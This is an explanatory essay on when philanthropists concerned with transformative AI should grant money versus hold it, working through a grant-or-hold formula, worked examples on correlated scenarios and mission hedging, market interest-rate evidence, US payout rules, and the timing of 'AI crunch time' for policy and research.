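# When to spend and when to hold: the timing of philanthropy for transformative AI

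## The choice and who faces it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philanthropists who want its arrival to go well fund research on keeping AI systems under control, work on laws and standards, and training for the people who do both. Besides choosing what to support, they have to decide how fast to give. A donor can grant most of a fortune this year, or invest it and grant it over twenty years, and one choice may do much more good than the other.

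A funder in this position has capital, proposals that look good but might turn out to be useless or harmful, and a reasonable belief that everyone will understand the problem better in a few years. That belief is a reason to wait, but the decisions that matter may already have been made by then.

### Three uses of a dollar

A funder can grant a dollar to direct work, spend it on learning and capacity, or hold it. Direct work is work that itself improves the outcome, such as a laboratory's tests of AI systems for dangerous behaviour or a campaign for a particular law. Learning and capacity includes forecasts, studies of which laws would help, fellowships for new researchers, and more grantmakers on the funder's own staff. A reserve is money that a funder has committed to a purpose and invested but not yet granted. For example, a donor who promises $40 million to AI safety and puts it in an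 index fund has a reserve of $40 million, which does not include any wealth the donor has not committed.

Direct work and capacity overlap. A grant to a new research group buys this year's papers and also a team that will exist in three years. But spending on learning and capacity earns most of its return later, so it competes with the reserve as a way to do more good in the future than the money could do today.

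Suppose a fund of $100 million has three proposals this year. The funder guesses that the best, for $5 million, would do 9 units of good per million dollars, the next, also for $5 million, would do 6, and the last, for $10 million, would do 3. The fall from 9 to 3 illustrates diminishing returns: each further dollar spent in the same period does less good than the one before, because the funder supports the strongest teams and projects first. The funder also expects each million dollars held back to do 5 units of good whenever it is granted. The fund's bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which it will make a grant, is therefore 5 units per million dollars. The fund makes the two better grants and holds the remaining $90 million. Its spending rate, the share of capital it grants in a year, is 10%.

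The last $10 million would do 30 units of good if granted now and 50 if held. A funder who looked only at the average could easily miss this, because all three proposals together would do 105 units for $20 million, or 5.25 per million, which is above the bar.

Learning more about a grant can change whether the funder should make it or hold the money. The estimate of 3 for the last proposal might be the average of two equally likely values, 10 and minus 4, since some grants do harm. A $1 million study that settled which was right would let the funder make the grant in the good case and hold the money in the bad one. The expected yield of that $10 million would rise from 50 units to 75, while the $1 million spent on the study would have yielded about 5 units in the reserve. All of this depends on the funder having some basis for estimates like 9, 3 and minus 4, which has been the main difficulty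 in AI.

### A funder short of good grants

Luke Muehlhauser faced this problem when he led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Muehlhauser uses "AI governance" to mean the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. In 2021 he wrote that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough strong grants to spend as quickly as it wanted, and he attributed this to three bottlenecks.

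One constraint was a shortage of suitable people. Open Philanthropy made its AI governance grants from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to effects on the far future. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist. Far fewer had the skills for AI governance, so the vast majority of his grants supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the outlook at all.

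Another was a lack of strategic clarity. Strategic clarity means knowing which intermediate goals make a good outcome from AI more or less likely. An intermediate goal is something a grant can bring about, such as a law or a research result, that should improve the final outcome. For example, a funder would have strategic clarity about compulsory safety testing if they had good reason to think it would lower the risk of catastrophe and wouldn't just push development somewhere less careful.

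The remaining bottleneck was designing research projects. Muehlhauser found it hard to define projects that would help clarify intermediate goals if the people doing them did not think about the issues as longtermists do.

The bottlenecks reinforce one another. With more clarity, the shortage of like-minded people would have mattered less, because Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued the right goals well, whatever their philosophy. But getting that clarity required research, which seemed to need like-minded people.

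Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field, and reported very little consensus on which goals were even net-positive. The veterans disagreed on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, possibly just because more veterans brought more views. He took the lack of consensus as a sign that the questions were hard, but did not require consensus before acting. One reader replied that hardly anyone had tried the standard tools, such as scenario planning, tabletop exercises or even a written list of plausible goals. If that reader was right, part of the confusion came from neglect, and money spent on learning could have reduced it.

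Open Philanthropy put its governance money into research on these questions, the few goals it had come to consider clearly worth pursuing, and building the field. When a proposal fell below its bar, it preferred to fund a better opportunity, perhaps in another cause, or save the money for when it expected better ones. Its traditional bar was "100x", meaning that each dollar granted had to do 100 times as much good as an extra dollar does for someone on an ordinary American income. By 2021 the bar was closer to 1,000x. For longtermist grants, the decision to save depended on a different threshold, which Open Philanthropy was still working out.

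Five years later, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* names a different constraint, staff time, as the main thing keeping the organisation from doing more. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. It still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones. It is hurrying because it believes that transformative AI may come within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

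That is good evidence that the supply of fundable projects has grown, but weaker evidence about strategic clarity. Muehlhauser was writing about governance, whereas the announcement deals mostly with technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and does not claim that people now agree on which intermediate goals help.

### What AI changes in an old question

Donors disagreed about timing long before AI was a concern. Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller built permanent institutions, while Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, required his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. Waiting has drawbacks in any field. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but moved slowly, partly to wait for more data. Lead damages children's brains irreversibly, and she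 regrets the lost years. Even so, a donor who came late to lead poisoning could still work on the problem.

An AI funder may not be able to wait indefinitely, because the field may have a deadline. That deadline would be the end of a critical period, when people make the decisions that shape the outcome and others can still influence them. Muehlhauser called this period "AI crunch time". A small example would be the months in which a government drafts its first binding rules for the most capable systems. Money still in reserve after the critical period has missed its purpose, even if the investments did well.

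The investments may also grow because of the rapid AI progress that the funder fears. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Ignoring tax and dilution, a donor who held shares between those dates could afford almost four times as many grants. A fund that holds AI shares will tend to have more money if the technology advances quickly, which is also when a safety funder most wants it. But the same progress shortens the time left to spend the money, and a funder whose reserve has quadrupled may overlook this and see only that waiting was rewarded.

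Money may also lose its use. After transformative AI, governments or companies might have so many resources that any foundation's would be trivial by comparison, or the institutions that give money its value might not survive in their present form. The probability of this is hard to estimate, and some people argue the reverse, that money will buy the most once AI systems can do the research themselves. An AI funder that misses an opportunity therefore cannot count on its capital being useful for the next one, as an ordinary endowment can.

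### Who holds the money at the end of 2026

The largest single pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, and nearly all of it is a stake in that company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that the foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. It began that year with about $14 million on hand.

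The OpenAI Foundation granted $7.6 million in 2024, committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying by when, and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion over the following year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). At that pace, granting the $25 billion would take 25 years. In December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on the *New York Times*, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Much of this has little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that work in community services, the arts and local journalism.

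Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has paid for most AI safety work so far. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff, and take advice from Coefficient Giving. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* describes Coefficient Giving as a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple are approaching a spend-down rate, a pace of giving that would eventually exhaust the fortune.

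Anthropic's co-founders and employees hold the newest money, most of it still in shares. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half the employees take part in the company's matching scheme for gifts of equity. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as KSL notes. The company has also committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company that may not pay for lobbying or political contributions. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval.

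Many individual donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in, the charity becomes the legal owner, and the donor recommends grants later. Outsiders can see little of what these accounts hold. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF*, a machine-written page best treated with caution, estimates the Anthropic founders' transfers to such accounts at $1 billion to $8 billion.

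The amount that reaches grantees each year is far smaller than these holdings. Coefficient Giving reports totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects over $1 billion for 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026). Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, reported over $50 million for 2025 in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds. The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the most convenient compilation of figures on smaller funders, but it warns that many of them are best guesses and that some money is counted twice.

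| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B expected | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $41M | $1B approved in eight months | All causes | Slashdot; 凤凰网 |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $50M | about $350M expected | 2025: all its causes; 2026: outside estimate for AI safety | *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*; *AI safety funder bulletin* |
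| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35M | $30M expected | AI safety, estimates | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M planned | AI safety, estimates | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M expected | AI safety, estimates | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

### What the law requires

American law requires some of these holders, but not the rest, to give away a minimum amount. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, must distribute about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year under section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code. The 5% is based on the assets' average value over the year, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. Grants and reasonable administrative costs both count towards it. A foundation that misses the deadline owes a 30% tax on the shortfall.

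A foundation with $1 billion must pay out at least $50 million a year. That is a mild requirement for a funder who takes short timelines seriously. A foundation that paid out only the minimum would still hold 77% of its capital after five years if its investments earned nothing, and it would keep growing if they earned more than 5% a year.

The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule does not apply to it. If it did, 5% of $167 billion would come to more than $8 billion a year. Donor-advised funds have no legal minimum payout either, and a limited liability company or a person with a brokerage account can hold money for charity indefinitely. A private foundation can meet much of its 5% requirement by granting to a donor-advised fund, which may hold the money without granting it.

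There is so little outside pressure to spend that a funder can hold a large balance without having judged that later grants would be better. The funder may be waiting for a share lock-up to end, lack staff to read proposals, or be busy. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on. One check is to ask which proposals the funder turned down in the past year and by how much they missed the bar. A funder with no list of such proposals has not yet made a decision about timing, and probably needs grantmakers, or an adviser who employs some, before it sets a spending rate.

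## Comparing a dollar granted now with a dollar held

A funder should hold its next dollar if

G × s × v1 > v0

and grant it otherwise. G is the growth of the investment, so a dollar that becomes three has a G of 3. The factor s is the chance that the funder still has the money later and can still spend it to effect. The good that one more dollar does now is v0, and the good that one more dollar does later is v1.

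Suppose a funder expects to triple its money in five years (G = 3) and sees a 60% chance that it will be able to use the money then (s = 0.6). Each dollar held becomes, on average, 1.8 usable dollars. Holding is better only if a later dollar does more than 1/1.8, or about 0.56, of the good that a dollar does today. If the funder's best guess is that a later dollar will do half as much good, it should grant now.

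The left side of the test is the fund's bar, so the fund should keep making grants until v0 falls to that level. For example, a fund could arrive at a bar of 5 units of good per million dollars by assuming G = 3, s = 0.6 and later grants that do 2.8 units per million.

Rising costs also reduce what a held dollar can buy. If an investment triples while the salaries of AI safety researchers double, the funder can hire only 1.5 times as many researchers. The funder can adjust either G or v1 for this, but shouldn't adjust both.

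### Why averages mislead

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and they tend to be correlated. Suppose a funder thinks two futures are equally likely. In a boom, AI advances quickly and the fund grows tenfold, but a dollar does a tenth of the good it does now, perhaps because the important decisions are already over. In a slow world, the fund doesn't grow and a dollar does as much good as it does today. In this example, v0 and s are both 1.

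- In the boom, holding yields 10 × 0.1 = 1.
- In the slow world, holding yields 1 × 1 = 1.

Holding is worth exactly as much as granting. But a funder who averaged G and v1 separately before multiplying them would get 5.5 × 0.55 and conclude that holding is about three times as good. That calculation describes a world where the fund grows a lot and money remains useful, a combination the funder doesn't expect.

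The general rule is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E[G × v1] = E[G] × E[v1] + Cov(G, v1)

Here the covariance is about −2, which lowers the answer from 3 to 1. The chance of being able to use the money, s, can also vary between worlds. If s were only 0.5 in the boom, holding would be worth 0.75 and the funder should grant, but using the averages would still give 2.3.

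The mistake can also understate the value of holding. If a dollar did twice as much good in the boom as today, and half as much in the slow world, holding would be worth 10.25, but multiplying the averages would give 6.9.

The remedy is to estimate G, s and v1 for each world, multiply them within that world, and only then average the products across worlds. Even a detailed forecast of investment returns is not enough to compare holding with granting, because the funder also needs to estimate what money would buy in the world where those returns occur.

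### How much the investment might grow

A broad share fund that earned 5% a year above inflation would grow by a factor of 1.28 in five years. With s at 0.6, holding would do more good than granting now only if a dollar spent then did more than 1.3 times as much good as one spent today. The case for a large AI reserve usually depends on much higher returns.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of "plausibly 10x to 100x" for a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously. They think investors have not priced it in. Forethought describes the conversation as informal and the research as early-stage.

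The growth of an investment in AI companies depends on how much world wealth grows, how much the companies' share of it grows, and how much of the companies the present owners keep. Owners' stakes shrink through dilution when a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. Suppose AI companies make up 4% of world wealth. If that share rose to 40% with no dilution and no growth in world wealth, the owners' money would grow tenfold. For a hundredfold gain, world wealth would also have to grow tenfold.

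That could happen if AI systems did most of the world's work and today's shareholders collected the profits. But AI could advance very fast without making those shareholders rich. Competition might pass most of the gains to customers, or the profits might go to companies that don't exist yet.

A mid-2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, went further. It estimated that a fund could multiply its expected share of world wealth by 400 if it invested very intelligently, very aggressively and free of tax until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimate starts with AI companies growing from 4% of world wealth to 60% after dilution, which would multiply the average AI investor's share by 15. To reach 400, the fund would have to multiply its share by about another 27 by borrowing to invest and choosing better AI investments than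 the average.

The author called the figure unstable and said they had not justified it. The figure left out the risk of expropriation and hedge fund fees, and the fees might halve it. For Anthropic alone, the author expected growth from just under 0.3% of world wealth to 13%, which would be a gain of about 22 times after losing half to dilution.

The factor of 27 is much harder to defend than the factor of 15. The author pointed to two AI-focused hedge funds that had recently grown about fivefold a year. One reader thought this was wrong by more than an order of magnitude, and another doubted that such returns could continue as the funds grew. A $10 billion fund that grew fivefold each year would have more than $6 trillion after four years. Long before then, its own purchases would push up the prices of the assets it wanted to buy. The best private companies may also want little outside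 money.

Borrowing can ruin even an investor who is right about AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about two thirds of its market value between November 2021 and October 2022. An investor who bought its shares at the start of that decline, borrowing a dollar for every dollar of their own, would have lost everything once the shares had halved, about five months before the release of ChatGPT.

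The estimate also concerns a share of wealth, whereas MacAskill and Davidson's figure concerns returns. A share is the better measure when what a funder wants to buy gets more expensive as the world gets richer, as computing power might. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that these shares would stop changing after a singularity, a transition in which AI takes over all labour, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. If so, a fund could increase its share only until the transition was complete.

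The table shows the effect of different growth figures over five years, with s at 0.6. The row for 400 uses growth in share as if it were growth in dollars.

| Growth (G) | Yearly return | Good a later dollar must do, as a fraction of a dollar today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 5% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 58% | 0.17 |
| 15 | 72% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 151% | 0.017 |
| 400 | 231% | 0.004 |

If a funder could expect a hundredfold return, holding the money would be better than granting it now, unless money were almost useless later. So the decision depends heavily on whether such returns are likely, and on whether they would come in worlds where money had already lost most of its usefulness.

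### What market prices imply

Anyone who expects a tenfold return has to explain why other investors haven't already bid the price up. A reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argued that if outsize returns were that easy, anyone able to earn them should start a rival to Jane Street, a large trading firm. This argument relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know. If the hypothesis holds, a funder should expect ordinary risk-adjusted returns from AI shares.

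*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the same idea to interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in thirty years, or to die in an AI catastrophe, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly.

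A simplified version of the theory behind this is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year would add 6 percentage points to the interest rate.

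Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably not near, or that investors were badly underestimating it. They noted that in the second case, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and do good immediately. A funder who thinks investors underestimate AI therefore has a reason to borrow to make grants now, as well as a reason to hold AI shares, though Nvidia's fall illustrates the danger of debt.

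The interest-rate argument is strongest against confident forecasts. Suppose investors saw a 30% chance that AI would make money worthless within 30 years, through extinction or extreme abundance. That is a yearly chance of about 1.2%, so it would add only about 1.2 percentage points to a 30-year real rate. A 90% chance would add almost 8 points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation in the next few decades, but investors may still give it a moderate probability.

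There are also doubts about the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make a future dollar less valuable, but a new good, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, might give people a reason to save for it. Investors might also save because wealth could buy them control of AI. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a future in which households control AI labour in proportion to their wealth. Lenders give up some of that control, so they demand more interest. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for control. In this model too, investors who expected transformative AI soon would push rates up.

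Rates have risen since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the US natural real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 percentage point. If AI were the reason, the natural rate should have jumped when AI news came out, but each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day windows around AI news. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

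*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found a similar pattern in bond yields, the returns that buyers earn on government debt. The July 2026 version covers 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected general AI sooner.

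In the simplest version of the theory, this means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to have that effect, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. The gains from AI might go to people who already own shares, and the households whose saving sets bond prices might then expect to be poorer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which would lower yields even as investors became more optimistic about AI.

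Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is consistent with investors expecting open models to spread the gains more widely, but doesn't prove that they did.

Company spending gives a more optimistic picture than bonds. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on buildings, chips and other capital in 2025. They are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending implies high expected growth with great uncertainty, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the result.

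A funder cannot infer directly from this what AI shares will return. Andrews and Farboodi noted in an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), that an AI company can be very profitable because it replaces workers slightly more cheaply, without making the whole economy grow much faster. Investors may also have good reasons to pay a lot for AI shares. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models people who buy them as insurance against losing their incomes to AI. With a 1% yearly chance of such a shock, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because the shares provide no insurance against extinction.

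Chen had AI agents write everything after the preface, and he lists several errors in the preface, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the mechanism is standard. If other buyers overpay for insurance, a charitable fund that doesn't need it gets a lower expected return. Chen's household, like most philanthropists, also can't buy the private shares that would protect it best.

A tenfold return is possible, but the public evidence isn't strong enough to make it a funder's default assumption. It is more defensible to treat it as one scenario among several and state its probability. The funder should also revise the expected return as prices rise. If AI companies went from 4% of world wealth to 8%, the remaining gain from growth to 60% would halve, from 15 times to 7.5 times.

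### Investing for the worlds where money matters

A fund can also use mission hedging, which means choosing investments that pay most when a dollar does the most good. For example, a funder who fears drought might hold grain shares, which would tend to rise when more people needed food. A mission hedge can be worth buying even if its average return is no better than the alternative's.

Suppose a boom and a slow world are equally likely. A fund of AI shares would triple in the boom and halve in the slow world. A broad fund would grow to 1.75 times its starting value in both, which is the same average return. The better investment depends on whether money is more useful in the boom or in the slow world.

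| Good done by a later dollar | AI shares | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in the boom, 1 in the slow world | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 in the boom, 1 in the slow world | 1.00 | 1.31 |

In the first row, the broad fund would need to grow by a factor of about 2.17 to do as much good as the AI shares. In the second row, the AI shares are the wrong hedge because they leave the funder with the most money when it is least useful.

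Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. One of his reasons is that his philanthropy is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster. This is plausible if fast progress brings dangers that governments aren't ready for, and if money can still speed up some projects. A funder might, for instance, be able to buy large amounts of AI labour for safety research.

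The case against holding AI shares is that a boom may leave too little time to spend the gains well. Manifund stresses that other donors who hold the same shares will also have become rich, and they may fund the best projects anyway. If AI develops slowly, there may be years to train researchers and build institutions, but a fund of AI shares would have shrunk. A large funder's own grants also have diminishing returns, so a tenfold gain does less than ten times the good.

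Buying AI shares may also help the companies the funder is worried about, and the fund's growth doesn't undo that harm. Owning the shares gives the funder's staff a financial reason to be lenient toward the industry. A funder that wants a mission hedge should therefore name the grants it would make with the extra money in a boom, because if it can't, it is probably just betting on AI.

### A fortune in one company

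Many of the largest holders, including the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, each depend on the shares of one company, which can fail even when the industry does very well.

Suppose one of five AI companies will grow 25-fold, each is equally likely to be the one, and the other four will become worthless. A fund would grow 5-fold on average whether it held one of the companies or equal amounts of all five. But suppose also that the good a fund does rises with the square root of its size, so that four times the money does twice the good. If granting everything today would do 1 unit of good, holding one company and granting later would also do 1 unit on average, while holding all five would do 2.24. Holding would therefore be better than granting now if the fund diversified, but only equally good if it held a single company.

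Even a small donor, whose grants are too small to exhaust the good opportunities, is affected by what other donors hold. If most AI safety money is invested in Anthropic, the field will be short of funds when Anthropic does badly, and a dollar from another source will then do more good.

A stake in one company can also be a poor mission hedge. Shares in a company with a strong interest in safety will be worth a great deal if it wins the race, but there may then be less for shareholders to fix. The shares may be worth little if a careless rival wins, when the need for money may be greater. A broad holding of AI companies would avoid some of this problem because it would gain from a boom whichever company led it.

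Donors can avoid capital gains tax on shares that have risen in value by giving them to a donor-advised fund before diversifying. An American who sells such shares can owe 23.8% of the gain in federal tax. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares now worth $10 million would keep about $7.6 million after selling them. If the founder gives the shares to the fund first, the charity that runs it can sell them and reinvest the full $10 million.

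That is a reason to commit money to charity early, but not to grant it early. A critic quoted in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls donor-advised funds a scandal because the donor gets the full tax benefit while the money "sits idle in an investment account". The same feature is useful to a funder that has deliberately decided to hold.

Tax also affects the highest estimates of growth. A fund that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years, but only about tenfold if it traded so often that it paid the top federal rate of 40.8% on its gains each year. The LessWrong estimate assumed no tax, although its author later wondered whether ordinary tax deferral would do almost as well.

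### Whether the money will still be usable

The factor s accounts for several ways a funder could lose the use of a reserve. A catastrophe could kill its owners, or a government could seize AI companies or tax away most of their profits. The funder's goals could also change over time (value drift), leading it to spend the money on something else, or the money could arrive after the important decisions. If a funder estimates a 90% chance of keeping its property, an 85% chance of still having the same goals, and an 80% chance of acting in time, each conditional on the ones before, s is about 0.61.

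Some of these risks are highest when the investments do best. A government has the most reason to take control of an AI company once it has become immensely powerful. A funder who expects a fifteenfold gain but sees a 50% chance that the state will take all of it should count it as a 7.5-fold gain. The risk of losing the money is separate from whether money remains useful, and a funder who has already lowered v1 for a risk shouldn't lower s for it again.

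Investors face a version of the same problem. Andrews and Farboodi explain that a payout has no value to an investor after human extinction, and might have none in a world without scarcity. If investors saw a 20% chance of such an outcome, they would demand 1.25 times as much in the remaining worlds to make up for it. A funder who looked only at those remaining worlds and left s at 1 would mistake this compensation for profit.

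A short table can show the whole test. Suppose a funder holds AI shares and considers three possible scenarios for the next five years, with v0 set to 1.

| World | Chance | G | s | v1 | Chance × G × s × v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 70% | 1.28 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Boom | 20% | 15 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| AI shares crash | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.97, so the funder should grant the dollar, though only narrowly. If a dollar in the boom did 0.2 of the good it does today, the total would rise to 1.18 and the funder should hold. The break-even value is about 0.12. Nobody can estimate the usefulness of money during an AI boom that precisely, so this funder should treat the two options as equal for now and find out what it could buy in a boom before putting more effort into forecasting returns.

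## Dating the periods when money matters most

To decide how long it can wait, a funder needs to estimate three dates: when powerful AI will arrive, when people will make the decisions that shape its effects, and the last day on which a grant can still affect those decisions. Forecasters publish estimates of the arrival date, but the last day for a useful grant can fall years earlier.

### From capability to the last useful grant

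Some decisions about AI come long after it gains the relevant capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the date on which AI can do something from the dates on which people deploy it and on which it transforms society. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because a change of wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a much shorter delay, with a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years. A funder who wants to help displaced workers could still do useful work during this delay.

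Other decisions come before the capability they concern. A company has to secure its computers before it trains a model worth stealing, and decide how to supervise an AI researcher before it deploys one.

The last useful day for a grant is the date of the decision it is meant to influence minus the lead time, which is how long the grant takes to have an effect. Lead time includes hiring, doing the work, and persuading people to use it.

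The European Union's AI Act illustrates this for policy. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators settled the rules for such models in December 2023, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. Suppose a new policy group would have needed 18 months to hire people who knew Brussels and to win the trust of officials. It would have needed its grant by June 2022, so a funder who waited five more months for ChatGPT would have been too late to start it. Planning around August 2025 would have meant missing the negotiations altogether.

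Funders who missed that date could still have had some influence. An established group could have used extra money in the middle of 2023, and in the first half of 2025 independent experts were still drafting the code of practice that accompanies the rules. But the later opportunities were narrower, because the code could only add detail to an existing law.

Technical research can take longer. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for developers using its service. Wide use came four and a half years after the paper, not counting the time needed to do the research or train the researchers. A funder who wanted a method ready for the models of early 2022 might have had to pay for it in 2016. Later improvements came faster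 because the companies already had teams and tools in place.

### Crunch time and the most influential century

Muehlhauser thought that the critical period, which he called "AI crunch time", could last from 1 to 20 years. In 2021 he guessed that if such a period comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He gave no argument for these numbers. Within these ranges, crunch time could end as early as 2027 or as late as 2075.

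He expected many of the decisions to be made by officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by AI companies with very large amounts of computing power, and perhaps by a few chip firms. He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time and would be hard to recognise that early.

The period when money matters most may already have begun, because people with the power to set the AI industry's pace are now arguing about what it should be. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. This dispute doesn't settle whether the period will last two years or fifteen, and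 a funder would spend very differently in the two cases.

Philosophers have debated the much larger question of whether the present is the most influential time in history. In 2019 MacAskill argued that this was very unlikely. He defined a time's influence as how much good a donor's resources could do for the long-term future if spent directly rather than invested. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million, given no other information. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 110,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in any other. MacAskill doubted that the arguments about AI were that strong, because people often reason badly about their own importance.

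He also argued that people have learned more over time about how to help the distant future. Someone who wanted to do so in 1600 would have had little idea how. If this knowledge continues to improve, later donors will be able to do more than present ones. Both arguments favour holding money.

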